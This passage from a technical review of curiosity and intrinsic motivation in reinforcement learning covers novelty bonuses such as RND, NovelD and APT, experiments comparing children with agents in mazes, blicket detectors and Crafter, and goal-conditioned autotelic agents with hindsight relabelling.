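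In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress again did best when there was noise and came just behind EDT when there wasn't. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem. Learning progress also has a built-in weakness, because a skill that takes a thousand attempts to show any improvement looks the same as static until then.

### Montezuma's Revenge

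For several years the standard test of these methods was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs through a temple full of traps, keys and locked doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent acting at random finds the first key once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million. Their comparison gives these average scores:

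| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent with a prediction-error bonus | 400 |
| Agent with no bonus | 2,497 |
| Agent with pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent with RND | 8,152 |

Only the agent with the prediction-error bonus got stuck between two rooms, so a badly chosen bonus was worse than none. Most of the RND training runs took 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

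Burda and colleagues also trained agents that never received the game's score. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. In the best setting, four of five runs reached 6,700 points at least once, because the keys an agent needs to see new rooms also earn points. They didn't keep scoring at that level, because an agent without task reward has no reason to repeat what is no longer new.

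Some of the progress on this game came from better agents and longer training, not from better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gave several bonuses the same underlying agent and tuned each one on the game. The older pseudo-counts matched the newer methods, with about 5,000 points after 200 million frames, and ε-greedy exploration did poorly. (The comparison used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that had helped it.)

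RND also failed to plan ahead. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the last room lies behind two locked doors. The agent therefore has to leave easier doors shut to save keys for those two. It received too little intrinsic reward for saving keys, and did so only rarely, by luck.

Ecoffet and colleagues passed these scores by a wide margin in 2019 with Go-Explore, which averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, picks a promising one and returns to it before exploring further. The original version returned by loading a saved copy of the game, which a robot in a real kitchen cannot do. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, and Montezuma's Revenge lost much of its importance as a test. RND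 has remained in use as a component of other methods, including NovelD.

### Bonuses that fade before the agent returns

Go-Explore's archive addresses a weakness of most intrinsic rewards. A novelty bonus has to shrink as a place becomes familiar, but it may shrink before the agent has finished exploring the areas beyond it.

A robot in a hall with two long corridors might explore the first 20 metres of the left one until it has visited every spot there 100 times. Under the 1/√n rule, each of those spots now gives a bonus of only 0.1. By chance, the robot then turns right, where each new spot gives a bonus of 1, and spends a long time there. Meanwhile, it may lose the ability to get down the left corridor. To reach the unexplored end, it would need to make a long run of correct moves for almost no reward, which is the sparse-reward problem the bonus was supposed to solve.

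In this failure, unlike the noisy TV, the intrinsic reward is low everywhere the agent goes, even though parts of the map are still unexplored. Burda and colleagues describe the fading rewards as stepping stones to new places, which the policy has to learn to use before they disappear. When they ran more copies of the game in parallel, they slowed the predictor's training to match, so that the rewards would not fade faster.

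*NovelD* deals with fading by rewarding the agent for crossing from familiar territory into new territory. *BeBold* (2020) sets out the same idea in terms of visit counts. For a move from s to s′, the reward is

r_intrinsic = max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

and the agent collects it only on its first visit to s′ in an episode. Without that condition, the agent could earn rewards by stepping back and forth over the boundary.

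Suppose that five places on the way to the frontier have counts of 1,000, 500, 100, 10 and 1. The agent earns 0.001, 0.008, 0.09 and 0.9 for the four moves between them, a total of 0.999. The terms in the middle cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so a path to the frontier earns nearly 1 however long it is. The left corridor would be worth about as much as the right one, and the rewards along it would grow toward its unexplored end.

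In a kitchen or a video game the agent can't count exact states, so NovelD uses the RND error to measure novelty. It therefore has some of RND's trouble with noise. Moving from a familiar wall to a screen of static counts as crossing a frontier, and the next screen of static will register as a different place.

### Novelty in details that do not matter

*APT* (active pre-training) aims at entropy directly. Its designers, Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, needed a way of estimating entropy without counting states. They treat each state as a point and measure how far it is from its k nearest neighbours among the agent's other states. A point with distant neighbours lies in a part of the space that the agent has rarely visited. The reward is

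r_intrinsic = log(c + average of dⁿ)

where d is the distance to each of the k neighbours, n is the number of dimensions and c is a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable. As an example, take four states on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 10, with n = 1, k = 2 and c = 1. The state at 2 has neighbours at distances of 1 and 1, so it earns ln(2) = 0.69. The state at 10 has neighbours at distances of 7 and 8, so it earns ln(8.5) = 2.14.

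APT's exploration depends on how it measures the distance between states. It compares compact descriptions of the states, which a network learns, and two descriptions can be far apart even when the difference doesn't matter. Lidayan and colleagues saw this problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They measured entropy over what the player was facing, what the player was carrying, and any improvement in the player's health, food, water or energy. By that measure, APT ended up with less entropy than the other trained agents, although it was the one trained to increase entropy.

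They suggest that APT and NovelD found variety in details such as the exact positions of nearby trees. The agents could see a window of 9 by 8 squares. If each square could hold only grass or a tree, there would be 2^72 (about 5 sextillion) possible views, so an agent could keep seeing new arrangements of trees for its whole life without picking up an axe.

Dangerous states may also be novel without being useful. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest it did this because dangerous states are hard to reach and stay in, so the agent had seen few of them. A kitchen robot with the same bonus might keep going to the edge of the worktop.

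A person can fix the problem by giving the agent a shorter description of the state, like the one Lidayan and colleagues used for their measurements. But then the person has decided in advance what is worth noticing, which is part of what a child has to learn. Lidayan and colleagues propose learning descriptions that keep only the features that help to predict one another, though they haven't tested this in Crafter. Empowerment would help in cases like static, which a robot can't control, but not when a robot scatters rice on the floor, because it has a great deal of influence over where the grains go.

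### Combining curiosity with a task

Most designers add an intrinsic reward to a task reward instead of using it alone. This can change which policy is best, because a novelty bonus doesn't generally have the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged. If the bonus's weight β is too large, the robot may keep opening drawers and never load the dishwasher.

Burda and colleagues reduce the conflict by having the agent estimate the intrinsic and task returns separately and add them. It can then treat the end of a game differently for each. If dying ended all future intrinsic reward, the agent would be too cautious to try a difficult jump towards a possible secret room, so they let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. The task return stops when the game ends, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

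The same difficulty has appeared in language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tests novelty bonuses in training models to solve maths problems. Adding the bonus directly to the reward made the results worse. The study instead trains separate "explorer" models with the bonus. With an RND bonus, this raised a small model's average score on five sets of maths problems from 45.6 to 48.9. Ordinary training for four times as many steps reached 47.3, so extra training alone could account for about half the gain. A bonus for distance from the nearest earlier solutions, similar to APT's, reached only 47.4.

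### A curious robot that learns commands

*Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026) connects curiosity most directly to child development. The researchers built a simulated robot like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a 16 × 16 pixel camera. In each episode, the robot faced two objects and received a three-part command such as "push left blue cone". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. They trained the robots on 60 of these commands and tested them on the other 120.

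The robot's reward had three parts:

r = task reward + η·(information gain) + α·(randomness of its actions)

The robot received the task reward when it carried out the command. Information gain was how much each new observation changed the robot's beliefs about its surroundings, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. The robot's actual beliefs are about continuous quantities, but a yes-or-no belief makes a simpler example. If the robot gives a 50% chance that an object is a pole, and touching it raises this to 90%, the gain is 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. The policy learns to seek out such changes while the forward model learns to make them smaller, so the robot has to keep finding something new.

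After 60,000 training iterations, each with one new episode of up to 30 steps, robots with a curiosity reward carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never trained on. Robots without it managed 41% at that point and 80.8% after 120,000 iterations. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training time but made little difference to what the robots could eventually learn, as Tinker and colleagues acknowledge.

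The robots without curiosity still received the task reward and the reward for random actions. The experiment therefore shows what curiosity adds to a task reward, but not whether a robot would learn these skills without that reward. The robots also had a tutor, a second voice that named what a robot had done whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, even the wrong one. The most successful robots were also curious about this voice, with a weight of 0.3 according to the supplement to Tinker, Doya and Tani's 2025 preprint of the study. Robots that were curious only about vision, touch and the position of their arm did worse.

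The robots did much better on untrained commands when the vocabulary was larger. With only four verbs, four colours and three shapes, success on these commands fell to 29%, even though the robots had again trained on a third of the combinations. They did equally well on trained commands with both vocabularies. A robot that has trained on "push left" with many colours and shapes is more likely to treat the verb as a separate part of the command.

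The robots resembled children in how they learned exceptions. English-speaking children often say "went" at first, switch to "goed" once they have learned the rule for the past tense, and later return to "went", so their accuracy follows a U-shaped curve. To look for a similar curve in robots, Tinker and colleagues swapped two commands, "watch magenta pillar" and "be near green pole", so that the robot succeeded at each only by doing the other. In nine robots out of ten, success on the swapped commands rose, fell and rose again. Without the swap, all ten improved steadily. The robots' internal representations also fit the comparison, since midway through training the robot grouped the exceptional "watch" command with the ordinary ones, and later moved it out of that group.

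Many robots never mastered the exceptions. Their final success rates ranged from 5% to 90% and averaged 51%. The test for a U shape was also lenient, since it required a dip of only 3% after smoothing and rescaling each curve. Tinker and colleagues report no swapped-command experiment without curiosity, so we can't tell whether curiosity affected the curve. They point out that earlier neural networks, which learned past tenses from examples, also produced U-shaped curves.

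This world is also tiny compared with a child's. It has 17 words and phrases, always in the same order, and two objects at a time. Tinker and colleagues stress that infants spend at least six months moving, watching and interacting with people before they show much understanding of language, and that they probably benefit from evolved abilities. The robots started without that experience or those abilities, and needed up to 1.8 million steps to learn six actions.

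## Comparing children and agents in the same environment

Tinker and colleagues compared their robots with children mainly by the shape of a learning curve. To find out which explores better, researchers have to put both in the same environment and score them the same way, which few have tried. Lidayan and colleagues, whose study is the most detailed so far, name only two earlier studies that compared children with agents directly, both by Kosoy's group.

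### What a fair comparison needs

Children normally explore real rooms, while most RL agents explore simple games. In slides from 2020, Kosoy and colleagues list other differences that make the two hard to compare. Children find fine motor control difficult, and agents excel at it. Children follow spoken instructions and switch easily between exploring and looking for something. A shared virtual world with a few simple actions removes many of these differences, but mostly by limiting what the child can do. The child can no longer bang an object, taste it or ask an adult what it is for, so the comparison covers only the kinds of exploration the agent can do.

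The form of the input can give either children or agents an advantage. If both see the picture on the screen, the agent has to learn to recognise objects, which children learned to do years ago. If the agent gets a label for each object, such as "tree", it skips this step, although it still has to discover that trees provide wood.

A score based on task reward would be unfair to a child who doesn't know what earns the reward. Researchers can instead measure how much of a map each player covers, or how many different things each player does. Both measures still depend on how long each player plays. If a player has a 10% chance of doing something in each round of a game, the chance of doing it at least once is 41% in 5 rounds and 93% in 25.

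Agents also do most of their exploring during training, so a trained agent that does well on a map is partly using what it found earlier. Children explore during the test itself, while they are still finding out how the game works.

The hardest decision is how to count a child's earlier life. In Crafter, the game that Lidayan and colleagues used, people played at about five steps a second, so the million steps each agent trained for would take a person about 56 hours. The children played for 20 minutes at most, so if we count only time in the game, each agent had at least 167 times as much experience. But the children were 9.4 years old on average. At 13 waking hours a day, that is about 45,000 hours, or 800 times the agent's total. Neither ratio is right, because most of a child's earlier experience is irrelevant to Crafter, but some of it helps a great deal.

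Researchers can narrow this gap by training the agent beforehand. Kosoy and colleagues suggest generating many practice mazes to teach agents concepts such as "wall" and "goal". This would supply only the knowledge researchers think to include.

### Children in mazes built for agents

Researchers train and test agents in DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D mazes and puzzles based on the engine of the video game Quake. Kosoy and colleagues gave children aged 4 and 5 a custom controller with the four actions an agent would have: forward, back, turn left and turn right. The children explored a maze for three minutes without a goal, then had to find a sweet in a maze with the same layout. Kosoy and colleagues divided the first 30 children into three groups by how much of the maze they had explored without a goal.

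| Group | Children | Maze explored | Average steps to the sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | 9 | 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | 10 | 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | 11 | 71% | 66 |

Kosoy and colleagues think the high explorers had built a more complete mental map. These explorers may also just have been better with the controller. A good map should have been especially useful in a third maze, where a wall blocked the most direct route, but the high explorers were no quicker there than the others.

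To see how systematic the children were, Kosoy and colleagues compared their choices with *depth-first search*, an algorithm that follows one path to a dead end, then goes back to the most recent junction with an untried branch and takes it. The children's choices matched the algorithm 90% of the time when they explored freely and 96% of the time when they were looking for the sweet. This suggests that a goal makes children search more systematically, although the search for the sweet always came second, so the children already knew the maze.

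The 90% is also less impressive because it includes dead ends as well as junctions. At a dead end the only move is back, which always matches. At a new junction with three arms, a child choosing at random would match two times in three, since either unexplored arm counts as a match.

No trained agent took part in this experiment. Kosoy and colleagues expected that most RL agents would be less systematic, because an agent with a novelty bonus has to find an interesting area by chance before it can learn to return there. In the conference version of the study, they tested 60 children aged 4 to 6 and compared their turns with those of depth-first search and of an agent rewarded for prediction error on inverse-model features. They report that the children differed from both algorithms at particular points in the maze. They worked out what each algorithm would have done at the places a child visited,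 so the comparison doesn't show how much of the maze an agent would have explored by itself.

The 60 children took part in an experiment on dense and sparse rewards. In the first round, children in the dense condition had a trail of apples leading to the goal, while those in the sparse condition explored a maze with no apples or goal. Both groups then searched for the goal without apples, and again after the researchers blocked the main route. Kosoy and colleagues predicted that the apples would help children at first but hurt them once the route was blocked, because children who had followed the apples would have seen less of the maze. The researchers also thought that some RL agents trained with dense rewards might never find the goal again.

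In the early results, the apples did make children explore less, but these children did no worse when the main route was blocked. Kosoy and colleagues say they don't know why. One explanation is that the apples had led these children to the goal, so they already knew where it was, while the other children had to find both the goal and a way round the wall. The two groups therefore differed in what they knew as well as in how often they received a reward.

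### A machine with a hidden rule

Much of the research on how children learn about causes uses a *blicket detector*, a box that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. The bead machine in Cook and colleagues' experiment worked similarly. The rule for lighting the box is *disjunctive* if one blicket is enough and *conjunctive* if it takes at least two. An *overhypothesis* is a belief about which kinds of rule are possible. It is useful because it carries over to a new box with different objects.

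In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a virtual blicket detector that both children and agents can use. They tested 85 children aged 4 and 5. Each child watched a video of two detectors and then tried a third with three new objects, two of them blickets. The video showed about half the children that one detector was disjunctive and the other conjunctive, but left the rules unclear for the rest.

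The study did not train any RL agents. It compared the children with two strategies that the researchers calculated, both of which choose tests for the information they provide. The third detector could follow any of 11 rules, seven of them disjunctive and four conjunctive. If all are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits. We can work out what each opening test is worth:

- One object alone lights the detector under 4 of the 11 rules and gains 0.95 bits on average.
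- Two objects together light it under 8 of the 11 and gain 0.85 bits.
- All three objects light it under every rule and gain nothing.

A test has only two possible results, so it provides at most 1 bit of information on average, and no strategy can average fewer than 3.46 tests. The strategy that plans ahead to keep the total low averages 3.55 tests, compared with 3.72 for the one that always takes the most informative next test.

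The children did much more than this and often learned less. They took 12 to 24 seconds on average to light the detector, depending on the condition, and went on playing for about three minutes in all. They ran 9 to 15 tests on average, many of them repeats. Of the children who had seen both kinds of rule, 71% gathered enough evidence to work out which objects were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. Both calculated strategies always gather enough. (After the first success, the experimenter asked whether there was something else the child wanted to try, so the children did not carry on entirely by themselves.)

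Kosoy and colleagues think the children were testing possibilities that the calculated strategies leave out, such as whether the order of the objects matters or whether the detector sometimes fails at random. About two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and about one in six tested the detector with nothing on it. The evidence about order is weak, because a child who puts the same two objects on twice without thinking about order will reverse them about half the time. The explanation is still plausible. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Jiang and Lucas found in 2024 that people deliberately choose tests to learn the general kind of rule, even when other tests would help more with the immediate task.

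It is hard to find a reward that would make an agent explore as these children did. If the agent is rewarded for lighting the detector, its best policy is to put all three objects on it every time, which teaches the agent nothing. If the agent is rewarded for identifying the blickets, Kosoy and colleagues expect it to behave like the calculated strategies. They could add other possible rules to the training, but would have to decide which ones.

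Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, trained RL agents on the detector and made the task easier in several ways. The agents received symbols instead of pictures, could place several objects on the detector at once, and saw the result of every action without having to press a button. They could decide when to stop exploring, within a limit of 25 steps per episode, and then took a quiz that gave a reward of 1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one.

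Two widely used deep RL methods, A2C and PPO2, trained for up to 3 million steps. With memory, they learned the rules they had trained on but did poorly on held-out rules. They could soon tell whether a new detector was disjunctive or conjunctive, but not which objects were blickets. A simple Q-learning agent needed only 292 steps on average to reach a perfect score. It learned faster because the simplified detector has so few possible histories that the agent can store a separate value for each, but this also means that nothing it learns applies to a new history.

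The children coped with new objects after watching six demonstrations, which seems a clear advantage over the agents, but the tests were not equally hard. In one version, the agents trained only on disjunctive rules and then met conjunctive ones, whereas the children who did best had seen both kinds of rule in the video. It is fairer to compare those agents with the children whose video left the rules unclear, only about a third of whom gathered enough evidence. Kosoy and colleagues also point out that with so few possible rules, the agents may not have had enough examples to generalise from.

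Unlike the children, the agents also risked ending their exploration too soon. An agent that acts at random has an even chance of starting the quiz at each step, so 97% of the time it stops exploring within five steps. When the researchers trained a different model on records of random play, it scored 0.16 out of 3. Requiring 15 steps of exploration before the quiz raised that model's score to 2.37 but made the RL agents do worse.

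### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Crafter gives players much more to discover than either of these small environments. A player needs food and water to survive, and monsters attack, especially at night. The player can make a wooden pickaxe from wood and use it to mine coal. The game records milestones like these as *achievements*, some of which require others first. When the player dies, the episode ends and the next one begins on a new map with an empty inventory.

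Lidayan and colleagues analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12, recruited at a museum, and 24 adults aged 18 to 25 from a university campus. A short video explained the controls. Nobody told the players what to aim for, and the screen showed no score. They could play for up to 20 minutes and stop whenever they liked. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average, about twice as many as the children.

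The researchers trained 13 agents on each of three rewards. The NovelD agents were rewarded for crossing from familiar to new situations, and the APT agents for spreading their visits widely. The third group, called Reward agents, received 1 point for each achievement the first time they reached it in an episode, and gained or lost 0.1 when their health changed. A fourth group acted at random.

Lidayan and colleagues scored every player in five ways:

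- *Achievements per episode* is the average share of all achievements reached in one life.
- *Overall achievements* is the share reached at least once in any episode.
- *Depth* is how far along a chain of required steps the player got.
- *Breadth* counts achievements level by level and stops at the first incomplete level, so a player who has missed one basic achievement gets no credit for advanced ones.
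- *Map coverage* is the average share of the map visited in an episode.

The table shows which group did better where the difference was statistically significant.

| Score | Adults or children | Children or APT | Children or NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievements per episode | Adults | Children | No clear difference |
| Overall achievements | Adults | Children | No clear difference |
| Depth | Adults | Children | No clear difference |
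| Breadth | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Map coverage | Adults | Children | Children |

Adults beat both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five scores. The Reward agents reached more achievements per episode than the children and about as many as the adults. That score is the closest to their reward, which gave them an advantage, but the result also shows that the learning method could master much of the game. The weaker scores of the other agents therefore probably come from their rewards. The children beat every kind of agent on map coverage.

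Children and NovelD agents showed no clear difference, but with groups of 26 and 13, a moderate gap could go undetected. Chance could also explain a few of the differences that did appear. Six groups and five scores allow 75 comparisons, and about four of these would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 even if all the groups were the same.

The scores also don't measure how quickly each player reached the achievements. Human players reached many of them in their first 500 steps, or about 100 seconds. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Lidayan and colleagues report that agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. The agents' scores come from 25 episodes spread evenly over each agent's training. Some of these episodes are from the first quarter, when the agents still chose many of their actions at random, so the averages understate what the agents could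 do by the end, though the human averages also include people's first attempts.

Lidayan and colleagues conclude that more effective forms of intrinsic motivation drive human exploration. But children tried as many new things as adults and got less out of them, and the researchers suggest this is because children know less about which actions are likely to work. A difference in knowledge could also explain the gap between adults and agents, since the agents started with no knowledge at all. The experiment can't show whether adults did better than the agents because of their motivation or because of what they already knew.

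### Entropy, empowerment and information gain

The researchers also calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment for every player. Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and empowerment tended to have higher achievement scores. Information gain also correlated with achievement in adults, but less strongly in children. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a child can achieve high information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect.

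Some of these correlations may come from how the researchers calculated the measures. The state includes what a player is carrying, so making a pickaxe puts the player in new states, which tends to raise entropy. Total empowerment is a sum over all the states a player has visited, so it also tends to rise as the player discovers more. Playing for longer can therefore increase entropy, empowerment and achievements together, and people in this study played for very different lengths of time.

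Information gain, by contrast, is an average per action, so playing for longer can lower it. Suppose a player tries ten different actions once each in her first episode. She scores ln(2) = 0.69 per action. If she repeats all ten in a second episode, that episode scores ln(3) − ln(2) = 0.41 per action, and her overall average falls to 0.55, even if the second episode brought new achievements. This could explain part of the weaker correlation without any difference in what children want.

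The result for information gain has also changed between versions of the study, while the results for entropy and empowerment have been more stable. An early abstract, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reports that human exploration correlated with all three measures. The 2025 preprint reports a correlation only for entropy and empowerment. The published paper again reports one for information gain, but mainly in adults.

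In every group, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might do best if rewarded for entropy early on and for empowerment later. But the pattern also appeared in agents that received no reward for empowerment, so it may result from the game rather than the players' goals. NovelD agents even ended with more empowerment than the children. The researchers did not train an agent with a reward for empowerment, which would be necessary to test whether empowerment improves exploration.

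### Children who say what they are trying to do

Children talked to themselves during the game at 16 words a minute, compared with 8 for adults. Lidayan and colleagues used a language model to identify remarks in which players stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", or asked a question. They included only players who had made at least five remarks, which left 10 children and 12 adults. Goals made up 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults'. The share of questions was nearly the same in both groups.

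Children who expressed goals in a larger share of their remarks also reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.80 (p = 0.005). The researchers found no such link for questions, or for adults. With ten children, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.95. The p-value is also not adjusted for the number of correlations the researchers could have tested. Two kinds of remark, two age groups and five scores give 20 possible tests, and a standard correction for that many would raise the p-value to 0.1.

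Lidayan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say the direction of cause is unclear. Stating a goal may help a child pursue it, or children who are keener on the game may talk more about what they want. Success may also lead children to state goals. One remark that the researchers classed as a goal was "now I can get some stones", which a child is likely to say only after making the tool for it. Researchers could test this by asking some children to say their goals aloud and others to play silently.

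### What else could explain the results

Nobody in the study had seen Crafter before, but 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, which has similar trees, tools and mines. Lidayan and colleagues found that this experience made no large difference to performance, though the test was weak for children because only about six of the 26 had never played. Adults did better than children even though a smaller share of them had played Minecraft, so that experience can't explain the gap between the two groups, but it could explain part of the gap between people and agents.

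In return, the agents received labels for the objects around them instead of pictures, so they didn't have to learn to recognize them visually. The researchers also lengthened the days and removed five advanced actions that would not fit on the controller. These changes made the game easier for people to learn in 20 minutes, but they also removed the part where longer training might have helped the agents most.

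The children were not a typical group either. Lidayan and colleagues recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12 and excluded those who didn't finish an episode or whom onlookers had interrupted too much. They then dropped everyone under 8, because many of the younger children struggled with the basics, including the controller. This probably raised the children's average. The study also provides no evidence about preschoolers, who took part in most of the experiments on free play and whose exploration first gave researchers the idea of learning from children.

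The results apply to agents that learned the game from nothing using one algorithm, Rainbow DQN, which dates from 2018. A large model that had already learned about wood and pickaxes from text would start much closer to where the children did.

The agents also couldn't set their own goals the way a child does when she says "I wanna get the tree". Lidayan and colleagues leave the comparison with autotelic agents, which do set their own goals, to future work, so we don't know whether they would have done better than NovelD or come closer to the adults.

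## Making an agent set and practise its own goals

Two children playing Crafter can see the same screen and press different buttons because one wants wood and the other wants meat. An ordinary policy chooses actions from the agent's observations alone. In *goal-conditioned RL*, the policy also takes a goal g as input, and the value of taking action a in state s becomes Q(s, a, g). Early versions trained a separate policy for each goal. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues trained a single network for all goals, so that what an agent learns about one goal can help it with another.

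### The loop

An agent that sets its own goals also needs a *goal generator*, which proposes a goal, and a test of success, which supplies the reward. Colas and colleagues describe how these parts work together. Suppose a robot is learning to slide a mug along a worktop, and each goal is a position for the mug, in centimetres from the left-hand end.

1. The robot observes that the mug is at 0.
2. The goal generator proposes 80.
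3. The policy chooses actions for that state and goal. A firm push moves the mug to 30, a gentle push moves it to 50, and the attempt ends.
4. The robot stores both pushes in its memory, together with the goal.
5. The test of success gives a reward of 1 if the mug is at the goal and 0 if not, so both pushes earn 0.
6. The robot updates its policy from the stored records. It may also update the goal generator and the test, and then it starts again.

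The robot has set itself a goal, but its reward is as sparse as the one for the dishwasher.

### Learning from a miss

*Hindsight relabelling* treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever the agent reached. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further right. Likewise, the robot can store its two pushes a second time, with 50 as the goal.

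| Push | Mug moves | Reward if the goal is 80 | Reward if the goal is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0 to 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle | 30 to 50 | 0 | 1 |

With the Q-learning rule, a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, replaying the relabelled pushes once raises the value of the gentle push (at 30, with goal 50) from 0 to 0.5. Replaying them again raises the value of the firm push (at 0, with goal 50) to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The robot got this far from a single failure, whereas the one in the dishwasher example needed two successes. It still hasn't reached 80, but if a network estimates the values, what the robot learns about 50 and other nearby positions should help it work out how to get there.

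Relabelling works because the goal affects what the robot does but not how the mug slides. It requires a learning method, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions the agent chose for another purpose. The agent must also be able to test for success at any goal, whereas an ordinary RL agent only receives rewards and can't look up what a different result would have earned.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabelling on a puzzle in which the agent has to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. A standard deep RL method could solve rows of up to 13 digits without relabelling, and easily solved rows of 50 with it. They argue that a novelty bonus wouldn't help, because a row of 50 has over a quadrillion possible arrangements, far too many to explore. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box, and the policies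 then worked on a real arm. Relabelling did better with a simple reward for success than with a shaped one. The arm needed some help to learn lifting, so half of its training attempts started with the box already in its grip.

The amount of relabelling matters too. In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios and colleagues (2025) added relabelling to the method behind AlphaZero. The agent struggled to learn from sparse rewards when it had too few relabelled records, but forgot earlier experience and became less stable when it had too many.

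Relabelling can't make an agent explore. If the robot never touches the mug, the only goal it reaches is leaving the mug where it is. Relabelling can also make luck look like skill. Suppose a robot tosses a coin 100 times, always aiming for heads, and gets 50 heads and 50 tails. If it stores every toss again with the actual result as the goal, it has 150 records of aiming for heads, of which 100 are successes, and 50 records of aiming for tails, all of them successes. A robot that learned from these records would wrongly predict that aiming for tails always produces tails.

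### Choosing what to practise

The simplest goal generator picks at random, which wastes time on goals that the agent has already mastered or can't reach yet. Many autotelic agents instead favour goals with high *learning progress*, here meaning a change in how often the agent succeeds. (The intrinsic reward of the same name measures progress in prediction.) Suppose that a robot compares its recent success rate on four goals with an earlier one. It picks a goal at random a fifth of the time and otherwise in proportion to progress:

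share of practice = 0.2 / 4 + 0.8 × (progress on this goal) / (total progress)

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the mug to a mark | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 5% |
| Open the drawer | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 65% |
| Stand a spoon in the mug | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 25% |
| Touch the ceiling lamp | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 5% |

The total progress is 40 points, so the drawer gets 5% + 80% × 30/40 = 65%. Without the random choices, the robot would never return to the lamp, even after learning to climb on a chair.

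Most of these agents also count a drop in success as progress, so they return to goals they are forgetting. If success with the mug fell from 95% to 75%, the mug's share of practice would rise from 5% to about 32%. One variant multiplies progress by the failure rate, to favour goals the agent still has a lot to learn about. In the table, this would raise the drawer's share to 72% and lower the spoon's to 18%.

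Other systems choose goals of intermediate difficulty, which are easier to identify because the agent needs only one success rate for each goal. But a goal that depends on a coin toss always has a success rate of 50%, so such a system can get stuck on it, as a curious agent can get stuck on static. Colas and colleagues point out that using learning progress avoids this problem, but it does so only if the success rates are estimated accurately. With 20 attempts behind each estimate, two success rates for the coin toss will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average, which is more than the robot's real progress with the spoon. Reducing that difference to 2.5 points takes about 500 attempts per estimate. An agent can get more attempts for each estimate by grouping similar goals and measuring progress for the whole group.

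People seem to choose in a similar way. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites experiments in which adults preferred tasks they were getting better at, and a 2025 study with similar results in 4-year-olds. In such experiments, though, the researchers supply the tasks.

### Who decides what counts as a goal

Colas and colleagues divide goal-setting into four things an agent could learn: how to describe goals, which descriptions are valid goals, how to test for success, and which goal to pursue next. They call an agent autotelic if it does the last of these, even if engineers have settled the other three. This definition is broad enough that it could include Agent57, the program that beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Agent57 picks a balance between task reward and intrinsic reward at the start of each episode. Its designers didn't describe this as goal-setting, but Colas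 and colleagues say that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we treat the balance as a goal and count the part that picks it as belonging to the agent.

In most of the systems reviewed, engineers define the possible goals beforehand, usually as positions for the agent or for an object. The robot with the mug, for example, can aim for any point on the worktop, but it can't choose to spin or hide the mug.

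Some agents learn their goal space from what they observe. In *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2021) tested this with a six-jointed robot arm and a ball in an arena. A network learned to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, and the arm used random lists of this kind as its goals. For each goal, it looked up the past movement whose result came closest, changed the movement slightly and tried it. It then scored the attempt by the distance between the resulting list and the goal list. This arm explored better than one that made random movements. The researchers did not have to specify that the ball's position mattered, but the arena contained little else to observe.

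In other methods, the agent also learns the test of success. The agent picks a number and acts, and it earns more reward if a second network can identify the number from the states the agent visits. Each number comes to stand for a different skill. Colas and colleagues count such agents as completely autotelic. But the reward only requires the skills to be easy to tell apart, and a robot could achieve that by standing in a different corner of the kitchen for each number.

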